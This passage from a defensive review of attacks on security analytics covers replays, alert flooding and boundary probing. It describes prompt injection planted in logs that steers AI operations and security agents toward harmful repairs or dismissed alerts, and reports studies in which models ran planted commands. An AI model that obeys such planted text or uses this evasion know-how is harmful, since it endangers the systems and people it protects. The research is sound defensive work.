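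Every phone in the cart reported its position and speed correctly, but Google's software mistook slow phones on a road for slow cars. Better security on the phones would not have prevented this. A digital signature can prove which device sent a record and that nobody changed it on the way, but Weckert's phones were genuine and nobody had changed their records. Weckert only had to know that the map relies on phones. In the 2023 talk, Kegelmeyer used the cart as an example of an attack on a machine learning system that needs no adversarial machine learning.

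### Staged scenes, false readings and replays

Weckert's devices accurately recorded a scene he had staged. An adversary who controls a device, or its connection to the defender, can instead send false readings or repeat old ones. Adversaries can also set off so many alarms that analysts cannot keep up.

| Method | What reaches the defender | What the adversary must control |
|---|---|---|
| Staging a scene | An accurate record of an event that the analytics misinterpret | Something the device observes |
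| Falsifying a reading | A record of something that did not happen | The device, or the path its data take |
| Replaying old readings | An accurate record from the wrong time | The device or the data's path, and a sample of normal readings |
| Flooding | Accurate records of many events that set off alarms | Any activity that triggers alerts |

Some staged scenes require far more knowledge than Weckert had. Kegelmeyer's talk also showed a jumper whose printed pattern hides the wearer from detection software, even though the camera records the jumper accurately. The designers had to study how such software recognises people to find a pattern that worked.

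The altered hospital scans described earlier are one example of deceptive data. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a coding agent chooses software libraries using telemetry on how often they have worked for other users. An adversary falsely reports that a secure library keeps failing and that a malicious one works, so the agent recommends the malicious one.

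To detect this, the same work suggests comparing the events that users' software sent with the events that arrived, checking whether one customer or account supplies most of the failures, and reviewing a log of configuration changes to see whether someone has redefined what counts as a success. These checks work best against a careless adversary. Weckert's 99 phones, each with a separate account and connection, would have passed the test for a dominant source. They would also have agreed with one another. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of AI in network operations, warns that sensors with a common source of error can agree and still be wrong.

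The best-known replay hid the sabotage of uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran by the Stuxnet malware, which was discovered in 2010. The control-systems specialist Ralph Langner published a technical analysis of Stuxnet, *To Kill a Centrifuge*, in 2013. One of the malware's two attack routines closed valves to raise the pressure inside the centrifuges. It first recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values, then played them back in a loop throughout the attack. Operators, alarm software and the plant's control program all received the old values.

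A replay passes any check that considers only whether a value is plausible, because the plant did produce every value in the loop. However, a 21-second loop repeats about 170 times an hour, including the random noise, and does not react when an operator adjusts the plant. Statistical tests can look for both the repetition and the lack of response. Time stamps and signatures would also expose a replay by someone who controlled only the network, but Stuxnet ran on the controllers themselves, where it could substitute the old values before any later check.

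### Flooding analysts with alarms

Flooding works because analysts have limited time. The example detector described earlier produces about a thousand false alarms and nine real alerts a day. If the analysts can examine 200 alerts a day and can't rank them well, they will see about two of the nine. If an adversary provokes another 4,000 false alarms, the detector will still flag all nine, but the analysts will probably see none of them.

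Ranking helps, but *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) found that it becomes less effective as traffic grows. The study simulated the logs of a large technology company, modelled on Google's published descriptions of its systems. It measured the share of attacks each detector found before raising ten false alarms a day. For one of the better detectors, this share fell from 62% to 32% when the number of people and the traffic grew tenfold. Nobody in the simulation was trying to flood the analysts. An adversary who picked events that resembled real attacks might do more damage with less traffic.

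Canale's most effective way to control the number of alarms was to give less weight to rules that fire often. A signal with score s from a rule that fires f times a day receives the weight

w = s/(1 + f/10)

so a rule that fires ten times a day counts half as much as one that almost never fires, and a rule that fires 90 times a day counts a tenth as much. With this weighting, false alarms rose only from 31 to 34 a day as the company grew tenfold. Plain signatures, which match each event against known bad patterns, went from 4,600 to 65,000.

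The weighting can make the system miss attacks, because a signal that becomes common can still indicate an attack. When employees installed 300 harmless new programs a day, the rule for programs never seen before lost nearly all of its weight, and the system found only 5% of attacks that used new malicious programs, down from 70%. A separate tool that scored the program files themselves found 95% of these attacks.

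Too many events can also overload the detection software. Canale tested several responses. Queuing events lost no attacks, but the detector fell hours or even days behind. Discarding events limited the delay to about a minute but lost attacks. Discarding only the system-monitoring logs, 14% of all events, did not reduce detection because those logs had contributed nothing measurable to it. The delay still grew when the remaining load was too high.

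### How log entries reach a language model

A sentence hidden in a log entry affects a conventional detector only through features such as its length, whereas a language model processes the sentence's meaning. The model's input, the *prompt*, is a single sequence of text containing both the defender's instructions and the log entries to be examined. The model has to infer from context which parts are instructions and which are evidence.

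Outsiders write much of the text in a defender's logs. A web server records the address a visitor requested and the name the visitor's browser reported, and a login system records the username someone tried. Failed requests tend to leave especially detailed entries because engineers need the details to find the fault. An attacker can plant text in such a field so that a model will act on it, a form of deceptive input called *prompt injection*.

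Researchers first studied prompt injection mainly in web pages and documents, where an attack depends on the model opening the right page. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that security logs remove this obstacle, because the defender deliberately collects whatever an intruder sends. A single request can therefore carry both an attack and text meant to convince the model that the attack is harmless.

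### Agents that act on telemetry

The risk is greatest when the model can act on what it reads. Companies have begun to use AI agents to keep their computer systems running, a practice known as AIOps. The agent runs on a schedule or when an alert goes off. It collects logs, performance measurements and traces (records of a request's path through the system), looks for the cause of the fault, and either recommends a repair to an engineer or carries it out.

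Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026) showed in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* that an outsider can steer an AI agent that investigates system faults. The attacker has no account, privileges or prior knowledge of the agent, and can only send requests to a public service. Some requests fail, and the system logs part of their text, which the agent reads during its investigation. The attacker writes this text to suggest a believable but false cause for the fault and a repair that would weaken the system. Earlier studies of misleading automated network defenders had assumed an intruder who was already inside and could alter telemetry directly.

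The team tested 36 combinations of three applications, two agent designs, two OpenAI models and three harmful repairs, with five trials of each. The repairs were installing software from an untrusted source, returning to a version with a known flaw, and loosening a security setting. On average, the agent chose the adversary's repair in 90% of trials, with a rate of 96% for GPT-4o and 84% for the newer GPT-4.1. The attack succeeded least often, in 82% of trials, on a hotel booking system. This was because the only telemetry an outsider could influence there was the web address in a trace, and encoding the address garbled the text.

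These figures count the agent's answer as a success whether or not an engineer would have accepted it. But human review may be a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the agents often looked up true details, such as the exact version of the server software, and added them to the false diagnosis. An engineer would then see an explanation that fitted the company's own system.

The team also tried ten cruder, standard injection texts, most of which told the model to ignore its instructions or play an unrestricted character. None worked, even on the easiest target. The agent recognised about half of them as malicious and ignored most of the others.

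This difference also explains why existing filters failed. Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 missed all the false diagnoses, and DataSentinel, an academic filter, missed 85%. None of the three flagged any harmless text. They check for attempts to take over a model, but a false diagnosis leaves the agent's task unchanged and supplies a wrong answer to it.

### Labels, summaries and advice

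Many security assistants only advise, so Pandey and Bhujang tested how planted text affects their advice. They had GPT-4o mini label log entries as harmless or malicious, summarise incidents and recommend a response. They combined these three tasks with four kinds of planted text and four levels of defence, which gave 48 conditions. Each condition used 200 synthetic log entries, 120 of them malicious.

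Direct commands to call an entry harmless never changed a label, and commands disguised as encoded data failed at every task. Text written as if it came from someone on the security team made the model label 68% of malicious entries harmless when there were no defences. The remaining kind of text imitated the structure of the log or of an earlier verdict, as if the entry had ended and an analyst had already reached a conclusion. It worked best on summaries, where it succeeded 96% of the time without defences.

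Summaries are vulnerable because the model has to decide which facts matter and how to describe them. In that 96% of cases, the summary left out the attack, played it down or concluded that no action was necessary, but it almost never explicitly labeled the entry harmless. A monitor that checked only for such labels would have missed nearly all of these failures.

The simplest defence put tags around each field and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. The other two added something to these tags: either a filter that removed suspicious phrases, or a fixed set of permitted answers. Success is easier to judge when the averages stand next to the results of the most effective planted text:

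| Defence | Average success over all texts and tasks | Best text, labels | Best text, summaries | Best text, advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 68% | 96% | 39% |
| Tags and a warning | 17.3% | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Tags and a phrase filter | 13.2% | 22% | 35% | 21% |
| Tags and fixed answers | 11.8% | 33% | 38% | 20% |

The averages make the defences look better than they are, because half of the planted texts hardly ever worked under any conditions, and a competent adversary would use one of the others. Against the best text for each task, fixed answers were no better overall than the phrase filter and may have been worse at protecting labels, though each figure has a margin of error of 7 to 9 percentage points. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that fixed answers did poorly on labels because the model still reads the false claim of authority before it chooses an answer.

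A simple simulator based on earlier research predicted that direct commands would work 92% of the time on undefended labels, but the actual rate was zero. Results on one generation of models may therefore be a poor guide to the next.

### Results on newer models

These experiments used benchmark applications or synthetic logs. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini date from 2024, and GPT-4.1 from April 2025. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models in April 2026, some of them much newer. Shah placed commands in 32 realistic log entries from cloud systems, gave each model five attempts at every entry, and intercepted whatever the model tried to run.

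When the instructions allowed repairs, Llama 3.3 70B ran the planted command in 86% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 54%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. When the instructions were to investigate without making repairs, the rate was below 2% for every model except Llama, which still ran the command in 30% of trials.

Models sometimes did harm even when they recognised an attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the planted text in 72% of trials, but in 19% it ran a risky command of its own. In some trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro removed the obviously malicious part of a command and ran the rest. Llama also ran dangerous commands in 44% of trials on harmless logs, so an agent built on it would be unsafe even without an adversary.

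Microsoft's filter caught one of the 32 entries and Google's caught none, although both detected the same texts when Shah removed the surrounding log format. Shah thinks timestamps, error levels and service names make a planted command look like ordinary operational text.

Canale's November 2026 study includes Gemini 4, one of the strongest models available that month, and the smaller Gemini 3.1 flash-lite. The models decided which security alerts to close and which to pass to analysts. Planted instructions led flash-lite to close one attack, while Gemini 4 closed none. Canale then let an automated adversary write cover stories, such as a claim that the activity was authorised, in fields that a real intruder would control. After each attempt, the adversary learned only whether the alert had closed, and it could try again.

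Flash-lite wrongly closed 19 of 46 attack cases without any cover story. With cover stories, the adversary got it to close 22% of the remaining cases on the first attempt and 56% within eight. Gemini 4 wrongly closed 4 of 28 cases without a cover story, and the adversary got it to close 17% of the rest on the first attempt and none in the next three. Gemini 4 was clearly harder to fool, although the adversary had only half as many attempts against it. Both models made enough mistakes on their own that an intruder might not need a cover story.

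### Removing or marking outsiders' text

Since filters have trouble recognising planted text, a defender can try to remove everything an outsider could have written. Pasquini and colleagues built a sanitiser that does this. Before the agent goes into service, the defender sends a unique marker through every public entry point and looks for where it appears in the telemetry. Software then derives a template for each kind of entry that contains the marker. In use, the sanitiser replaces the outsider's part of a matching entry with a neutral placeholder, such as a numbered user. The same text always receives the same placeholder, so the agent can still see that one visitor caused 50 errors. Engineers keep the original logs.

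The sanitiser stopped every attack in the study. To test whether it impaired ordinary work, the team gave an agent 12 ordinary faults to diagnose or repair, three times each. The agent succeeded in 18 of the 36 runs without the sanitiser and in 17 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. The protection depends on finding every field that outsiders can influence, and free-form entries may not fit a template. It also does nothing against an adversary who has compromised one of the agent's tools.

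The sanitiser would be harder to use on security logs. Pasquini and colleagues could remove outsiders' text because an agent rarely needs it to find a misconfigured port or a crashed service, but in an intrusion that text is often the evidence. For example, an attempt to attack a database through a web form appears in the address or form field that the sanitiser would replace. Pasquini and colleagues expect their attack to work on AI systems in security operations centres as well, but did not test the attack or the defence there.

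A security tool may therefore have to keep the text and mark who wrote it. Manivannan and Alharthi (2026), in *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, apply this idea to decoys, which are systems with no legitimate use, so any contact with them is suspicious. They built a decoy storage area in Amazon's cloud and an AI agent that investigates whoever touches it. The intruder writes part of a decoy's logs, though the logs might seem unusually trustworthy because they contain so little ordinary activity. The cloud provider records file names and browser descriptions that the visitor chose. If visitors can add files, an intruder who suspects a decoy can write text there for the defender's agent to read.

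Manivannan and Alharthi propose separating the fields that the cloud provider generates from those that the visitor supplies. The system would use only the provider's fields to group events by intruder. It would limit the length of the visitor's fields, neutralise special characters, enclose the result in clear boundaries and tell the model to treat it as data. They state that their prototype implements only the grouping rule. The prototype fully reconstructed nine of ten test intrusions, but these involved actions such as listing, downloading and deleting files, so the results do not show how the design would handle planted instructions. Pandey and Bhujang's results suggest that boundaries and a warning will help but will not be enough.

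It is also difficult to keep track of where text came from during a long investigation, because agents condense what they have read into summaries. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, recommend that the software around the model label each piece of content with its source and trust level, and carry these labels through every summary. They cite a study in which 48 of 49 combinations of models and memory systems sometimes kept a claim but lost the limits its source had placed on its use. Storing a label with each memory eliminated the unauthorised actions this loss had caused.

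Trust labels must come from a source the adversary cannot write to. In another experiment that Shah and Kathrotia cite, a single planted line imitating a statement of origin defeated a simple check in most of the runs the check should have flagged. Matching each result to the request that produced it closed this gap. A labelling rule can also be too cautious to be useful. If a summary takes the lowest trust level of anything in it, one outsider's log entry makes the whole summary untrusted, so Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising trusted and untrusted material separately. They list flooding the agent with events as an unsolved problem.

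### Requiring evidence for a harmless verdict

Defenders can also make it harder for the model to dismiss an alert. Pandey and Bhujang recommend that a model cite specific fields whenever it judges an alert harmless, and that it never advise inaction without evidence that software can check. They did not test these rules, but in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested a related one on ordinary telemetry with no planted text.

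Agents received 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from attacks, and could search the surrounding logs. Five common agent designs all missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. One cause was that agents took an empty search as a sign that the alert was harmless. When every search came back empty, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. Asking an agent to review its own reasoning made the results worse. One design corrected 16 wrong decisions this way but changed 79 correct decisions to wrong ones.

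Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one model investigates an alert and reaches a verdict, a second challenges the verdict without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a third decides. The third model may dismiss an alert only if there is positive evidence that the activity was harmless or the search was thorough enough to justify closing the alert. Missed attacks fell to 3.1%. The system sent 18.4% of alerts to human analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other designs, and cost about 11 cents an alert, roughly the same as the most expensive of them. Nearly all the attack alerts came from scans of a web server, so the results may not apply to quieter intrusions.

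A rule that requires models to cite evidence does not by itself solve the problem of false evidence. Every event that Canale's models cited was real, and on attacks more than half of the cited events were part of the attack, yet the models still closed many of those alerts. Software can easily check that a cited event exists, but checking that it supports the verdict is much harder. If the cited field contains a cover story, the citation repeats what the intruder wrote. The rule should therefore accept only evidence that outsiders cannot write, such as the company's own record of approved maintenance.

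Canale limited what the model could decide. Alerts with a high risk score went straight to analysts, and the model could close others only if it reported at least 90% confidence. With these limits, the automated adversary's success rate within its allotted attempts fell from 56% to 30% against flash-lite and from 17% to 8% against Gemini 4.

In a complete system with better detectors, 102 of the 127 attacks that the detectors found reached analysts regardless of the model's verdict. The adversary wrote cover stories for seven of the others and got two alerts closed, but analysts would still have heard of both attacks because they had set off other alerts, based on records the adversary could not write. The limits did not prevent the model's ordinary mistakes. On three new simulated networks without cover stories, Gemini 4 closed every alert for 4 of the 23 attacks that depended on its verdict.

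## Probing the analytics to learn their limits

The automated adversary in Canale's study probed by trying one cover story after another and learning each time whether the alert had closed. An attacker probes to get information, so a probe can succeed even when the detector blocks it.

An adversary may probe a model to find its decision boundary, so that a later attack can stay just on the accepted side. With enough answers to its queries, the adversary can also build a working copy of the model and test attacks on it in private. It may also probe for facts about the training data, such as whose faces or which malware samples the defender has collected.

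Probing is difficult to prevent because a prober uses the same channel as ordinary customers and sees only what they see (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2017, *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains*).

### Finding a threshold

Suppose a bank holds every transfer at or above a secret limit, and an adversary knows that the limit is a whole number of dollars from 1 to 1,024. The adversary sends $512. If the bank holds the transfer, the limit is between 1 and 512, and if the transfer goes through, the limit is between 513 and 1,024. If the adversary keeps testing the middle of the remaining range, each answer halves the number of possible values, so ten transfers are enough to find the limit, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Doubling the range adds one transfer, so finding a limit among a million values takes 20.

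A more informative response makes this even easier. If the bank reported how far each transfer was from the limit, one query would be enough.

Most detectors weigh many features at once, so mapping the whole boundary between what they accept and what they flag could take an enormous number of queries. But an adversary with a particular attack in mind only needs to find one input close to that attack that the detector accepts.

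### How many queries a cheap evasion needs

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how many queries it takes to find such a point. Their adversary is a spammer with an ideal message x*, which the filter blocks. Every change makes the message less effective, so an altered message x has the cost

a(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢ*|

where aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. The spammer wants the cheapest message that the filter accepts, or one that costs only slightly more. Lowd and Meek considered a type of filter easy to evade if the number of queries grows polynomially with the number of features, for example in proportion to their square. If it grows exponentially, every extra feature multiplies the work.

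Lowd and Meek studied linear filters, which add up a weight for each feature and compare the total with a threshold. These filters are easy to evade when features can take any value. The evasion that takes the least effort changes only the feature with the most effect for the effort required, and the spammer can find that feature with searches like the one for the bank's limit. Words are harder because each is either present or absent, and changing one may not be enough. Lowd and Meek proved that finding out whether a given word ever affects the filter's decision is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. But they found an efficient method of evasion that never needs more than twice the minimum number of changes, provided that all changes take the same effort.

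To test it, they trained two linear filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled. The simulated spammer could send messages to a test account, see which ones the filter blocked, and add or remove words from one of three lists. Each row summarises up to 1,000 runs:

| Words the spammer could change | Filter | Median number of changes | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
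| 23,000 dictionary words | Naive Bayes | 23 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| 23,000 dictionary words | Maximum entropy | 10 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| 1,000 common words | Naive Bayes | 34 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| 1,000 common words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| 1,000 random words | Naive Bayes | 31 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| 1,000 random words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

More than half of the successful runs came within 17% of the lowest possible cost, and none exceeded it by more than 50%. These figures exclude runs in which the spammer never found a word that changed the filter's answer, which made up 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against maximum entropy. Lowd and Meek thought trying a different pair of starting messages would usually solve this.

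Someone who plans to send millions of advertisements may find it worthwhile to send nine thousand test messages first, but an intruder who expects to be investigated after a few alarms could not risk that many. However, Lowd and Meek designed their method to be easy to analyse, and they expected knowledge of how spam filters work to greatly reduce the number of queries.

Five years later, *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the theory to detectors with curved boundaries. A region is *convex* if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, as in a ball or a cube. The results cover any detector whose accepted region or alarm region is convex. This includes linear filters, a version of the traffic detector that Rubinstein and colleagues poisoned, and the detector that Kloft and Laskov studied, which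 accepts everything within a fixed distance of an average.

Reconstructing a convex boundary can take exponentially many queries, but Nelson and colleagues showed that finding a low-cost evasion is much easier. Suppose the alarm region is convex and cost is the weighted sum in Lowd and Meek's formula. If any point of cost C escapes the alarm, so does some point of cost C that differs from the planned attack in only one feature. With D features, the adversary can therefore test a whole cost level with 2D queries, one raising and one lowering each feature, and then narrow down the lowest cost that escapes the alarm by repeatedly halving the range.

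For example, if a detector has 100 features and an adversary knows the lowest cost only to within a factor of 1,024, getting within 10% of that cost takes seven rounds of at most 200 queries each, for a maximum of 1,400.

The result depends heavily on how the adversary measures cost. If cost is straight-line distance instead, the same precision can require more than 10³⁷ queries in the worst case. The result also depends on which region is convex. Anomaly detectors often have a convex accepted region, and for these the paper's method needs roughly D⁵ queries, where D is the number of features, or about ten billion for 100 features. This growth is polynomial, so these detectors count in theory as easy to evade, but an outsider could not send that many probes to a real network unnoticed.

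Huang and colleagues explain why the theoretical results, whether encouraging or discouraging, don't carry over directly to practice. In the theory, the adversary can query any combination of feature values, but a real spammer has to write an email that produces those values, and some combinations match no possible email. On the other hand, a real adversary doesn't need the best possible evasion and can stop at the first one that is good enough. The proofs also assume that the detector stays the same throughout the search.

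### A thousand probes against an unknown model

Sethi and Kantardzic studied an adversary who would settle for any evasion, however far from a planned attack. The adversary knew which features the detector used and the range of each, but not the type of model or its training data. It could send 1,000 probes and learn only whether the detector accepted each one. It then had to produce 2,000 new records that the detector would accept.

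The study compared two strategies. In the first, the adversary collected accepted probes and generated new records near and between them. In the second, the adversary placed probes close to the detector's decision boundary and used the results to train a simple linear copy of the detector, which could then be queried without limit.

The ten datasets included three from security: spam, network intrusions and the mouse movements that some websites use to tell people from bots. Against linear detectors, 97.7% of the records from the first strategy and 91.2% of those from the copy passed, averaged over all ten datasets. The results for the security datasets varied much more once the defender used other models:

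| Defender's model | Spam: near accepted probes / from copy | Intrusions: near accepted probes / from copy | Mouse movements: near accepted probes / from copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 93% / 71% | 99% / 93% | 99% / 97% |
| Support vector machine with a curved boundary | 48% / 84% | 100% / 99% | 99% / 92% |
| Single decision tree | 8% / 11% | 89% / 54% | 97% / 83% |
| Random forest | 99% / 98% | 92% / 27% | 93% / 89% |
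| Google's online prediction service, model unknown | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 99% / 97% |

Even inaccurate copies helped the adversary evade the detectors. On the intrusion data, the copy of the linear detector classified only 55% of the original records correctly, yet 93% of the records it helped generate got through, because an adversary needs to know only part of the region that the detector accepts. The decision tree for spam did well because it relied on a few key features, which the adversary's randomly scattered changes mostly missed. But the random forest, which combines 50 such trees, did very badly on the same data, so more complex models are not reliably safer.

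These success rates overstate the danger because a record counted as a success whenever the detector classified it as legitimate. Nobody checked whether the record could do any harm or even correspond to a real email or connection. Many of the detectors accepted large areas of the feature space that real data probably never occupy. In the linear intrusion test, 91% of the exploratory probes were accepted. Lowd and Meek's spammer needed far more queries partly because the final message still had to resemble the original advertisement.

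The study also tested a blacklist, for which the defender saved the first 2,000 attack records and blocked anything similar. This stopped an average of 45% of the next batch from the first strategy. The copy produced more varied records, and the blacklist stopped none of them on eight of the ten datasets.

### When retraining does not help

When an adversary learns to evade a detector, defenders usually train a new one on examples of the evasion. This works only if something still distinguishes the attacks from honest activity. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues, 2018) argues that a strict detector can make recovery harder. A detector that uses every informative feature and accepts only a narrow range of values is hard to evade. But an adversary who does evade it will have learned to match honest records on every one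 of those features, so a new detector trained on the same features will be unable to tell the attacks from honest records.

One proposal is to hide the importance of some features from probers. For instance, a company's detector might judge machines by bytes sent and new destinations, while the defender also records login times but doesn't use them in the detector's decisions. An adversary who has probed the detector would know which byte counts to imitate but have no reason to imitate normal login times. The defender could then use the login times to notice the evasion and train a replacement detector.

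Holding features in reserve makes the first evasion easier, because the detector in use has less information. The plan also depends on keeping those features secret. Sethi and colleagues acknowledge the general principle that security should not rely too much on obscurity, and an insider could reveal the features. Once the replacement detector uses them, probers can start to learn them too, so the defender can repeat the plan only while good features remain in reserve.

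### Copying models and recovering training data

An adversary may also want to copy a model for reasons other than evasion, which was the purpose in the experiments above. Kegelmeyer, Wendt and Safta (2019), in *An Overview of Training Data Security Vulnerabilities*, describe copying as using someone else's model as a cheap source of labels. The adversary collects unlabelled records, sends them to the model and trains a new model on the answers. The copy may help the adversary learn about the original training data. It also lets the adversary run later experiments on a machine that the defender can't observe, much as stealing the model from storage would.

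An approximate copy is usually enough, but an exact one may be possible for some models. A decision tree consists of a series of thresholds, and its reported confidence can jump when an input crosses one of them. At the time of the talk, the Sandia team was working on a method to recover the thresholds precisely from these jumps.

Confidence scores can also expose individual training records. Kegelmeyer and colleagues illustrate this with a system trained to recognize ten people's faces. The adversary knows one person's name but not their face, and starts with a meaningless image, for which the system gives each of the ten names a score of 10%. The adversary repeatedly alters the image to raise the score for the chosen name to 30%, then 60%, then 85%. As the score rises, the image comes to resemble that person's face in the training data.

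A related attack, *membership inference*, tests whether a record the adversary already has was part of the training data. Models tend to be more confident about records they were trained on. The adversary trains its own model on some records, holds others back, and scores both groups. It then trains a second model to distinguish the two groups by their scores, and applies that model to the scores from the defender's system. A malware author might be able to use this attack on a malware detector to learn whether the defender already has a particular sample.

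Models that predict text may memorise rare strings, such as an identity number that appeared once in the training data. An adversary can enter the words that would come before the number, see which digit the model gives the highest probability, add that digit to the input and repeat for the next. The same weakness could expose details from confidential incident reports if a defender has trained a language model on them.

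Withholding the scores blocks the attacks that depend on them, but an adversary who has tampered with the training software can still extract data through labels alone. In an example from Kegelmeyer and colleagues, the altered software adds meaningless images to the training set and gives each one a label that encodes one bit of a secret picture. The model learns these labels along with the real ones. Later, the adversary sends it the same images and reads the picture from the answers. At one bit per answer, a grey-scale picture of 100 by 100 pixels would take 80,000 queries. The attack is slow and needs much more access than ordinary probing.

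### What the operator needs to see

Operators often need the same scores that leak training data. Kegelmeyer's 2023 talk gives the example of a military system that classifies what its sensors see as an enemy tank, enemy truck, friendly tank, friendly truck or bus full of schoolchildren. If the system reports a score for every class, anyone who can query it may be able to reconstruct sensitive training images of enemy vehicles. Reporting only "enemy tank" protects those images but withholds the scores from the operator.

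But the label alone doesn't show the system's confidence. The system might have assigned 70% to "enemy tank" and 0% to "school bus", or 40% and 20%. An operator deciding whether to fire would want to know which.

Other kinds of explanation have the same problem. A heat map that shows which parts of an image influenced a decision helps an operator judge whether the decision makes sense, but it also shows an adversary which parts to change. Kegelmeyer recommends revealing no more about a model than necessary, thinking carefully before releasing anything beyond a classification, and being cautious with explanation tools.

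The dilemma is less severe when the operator and the adversary see different outputs. A bank's fraud analysts can see full scores while customers learn only whether a payment went through. This separation fails if an intruder takes over an analyst's account or an enemy captures the device. A company that sells its detector also can't be sure which customers are honest. An "unsure" label would be a compromise that warns the operator without giving exact figures, but it creates two boundaries for a prober to find, one at each end of the unsure range.

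### Fewer, noisier and false answers

Giving coarser answers, such as yes or no instead of a score, protects the training data better than it protects the decision boundary. Lowd and Meek, Nelson and colleagues, and Sethi and Kantardzic all assumed an adversary who receives only yes-or-no answers. Kegelmeyer recommends *differential privacy*, where practical, to protect the training data while still reporting scores. Differentially private methods limit how much any one training record can affect the result, but they do not hide the boundary.

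Rate limits slow some searches far more than others. At 100 queries a day, finding the bank's limit still takes less than a day. Sethi and Kantardzic's 1,000 probes would take ten days, and the median searches against Lowd and Meek's filters would take between 90 days and seven years. An adversary with ten accounts could divide each of these times by ten. Limits work better if the detector changes during the search, because early answers then go out of date. Huang and colleagues consider retraining a possible defence for this reason, but Lowd and Meek left open how much of an adversary's knowledge would still hold after retraining.

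Randomisation makes individual answers unreliable. Sethi and colleagues give the example of a filter that answers correctly only 80% of the time. If its errors are independent, an adversary can ask each question 11 times and take the majority answer, which will be right 98.8% of the time. Finding the bank's limit would then take 110 queries instead of ten, with an 89% chance that every step is correct. This modest delay does not justify making the wrong decision on one in five honest transfers.

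A better approach is to train several good detectors and choose one at random for each decision. Sethi and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues in which this made the detectors harder to copy, with little loss of accuracy. But favouring the most accurate detector and using the others only occasionally may not be worthwhile. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) reports a finding that the defender's best policy tends to be either to choose among the detectors with equal probability, regardless of their accuracy, or not to randomise at all.

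A defender can also look for series of related queries. Nelson and colleagues admit that their efficient search is not covert. It sends many points that each differ from the planned attack in a single feature, so someone who compared them could work out the attack. A defender who recognises the pattern could block the account before the search is complete. However, attackers who know about this monitoring can defeat it by varying and spacing out their queries, and they do not need to send any more once they have a usable copy.

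### Misleading the prober

A defender could send false answers to a suspected prober instead of blocking them. Huang and colleagues called this promising in 2011 but noted that nobody had yet proposed a proven defence against evasion. In December 2025, Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini tested a version of the idea on a network intrusion detector (*Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS*).

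Their adversary may see no explicit verdict at all and instead infer the detector's behaviour from signs such as response time. The defence watches these signs for sudden changes and compares recent traffic with a record of normal traffic. It then adds random noise to features before the detector sees them, so that a 600-byte packet might be recorded as 603 bytes. Each feature i receives noise between −εᵢ and εᵢ, where

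εᵢ = ε(base) + αδᵢ

Here δᵢ measures how far the feature has moved from normal, and α sets how strongly the defence reacts. The more an adversary varies a feature, the less reliable the answers about it should become.

Ennaji and colleagues report that the defence made the detector more accurate under all three attacks they tried. Over the same tests, the share of attacks it caught fell:

| Attack | Accuracy without defence | Accuracy with defence | Attacks caught without defence | Attacks caught with defence |
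|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet probing with small changes | 85.2% | 89.1% | 18% | 3% |
| Attacks developed on a separate model | 25.5% | 61.5% | 95% | 42% |
| Search along the boundary (100 records) | 17.0% | 90.0% | 10% | 1% |

Accuracy is misleading here because most of the traffic was harmless. The full test set had 1,314,720 records, of which 143,849 were attacks, so a detector that never raised an alarm would also be 89.1% accurate. In the quiet probing test, the defence removed most of the false alarms but also nearly all of the correct ones, leaving 97% of attacks undetected. Ennaji and colleagues suggest that the few attacks it still caught would expose reckless intruders, but a detector that misses so many attacks has lost most of its value.

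The likely reason is that the noise goes into the detector's own input, so it may mislead the detector as well as the prober. A safer design would classify the true record, send that verdict to the analysts and falsify only what the prober can see. The study did not test this.

It also did not measure what happens to honest users who look like probers. When the defence activated only on suspicion, it altered just 100 of the 1.3 million records and left overall accuracy unchanged at 99.25%. This suggests that the defence has little effect on ordinary traffic, but it does not show how many of the 100 altered records came from honest users.

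Some honest behaviour closely resembles a boundary search. A customer whose payment fails may try again with smaller amounts, and an engineer may remove parts of a blocked file one at a time to find what triggered the filter. Honest users also greatly outnumber adversaries. Suppose a bank has a million customers, 20 of them probers, and misleads anyone its monitor flags. If the monitor flags every prober and one in 10,000 honest customers, the bank will mislead about 100 honest customers along with the 20 probers.

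The harm to those customers depends on the false response they receive. A false refusal could stop a legitimate payment, and a false acceptance could leave someone believing that they had paid the rent. Customers who are simply blocked at least know that something is wrong, so they can complain and get it corrected. The defender can't explain a deception to honest customers without also revealing it to the prober.

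## Access to stored data and analysis tools

An intruder who gets into the analytic facilities can look up how a detector works instead of having to infer it from the outputs, as a prober does, and may also be able to change the detector.

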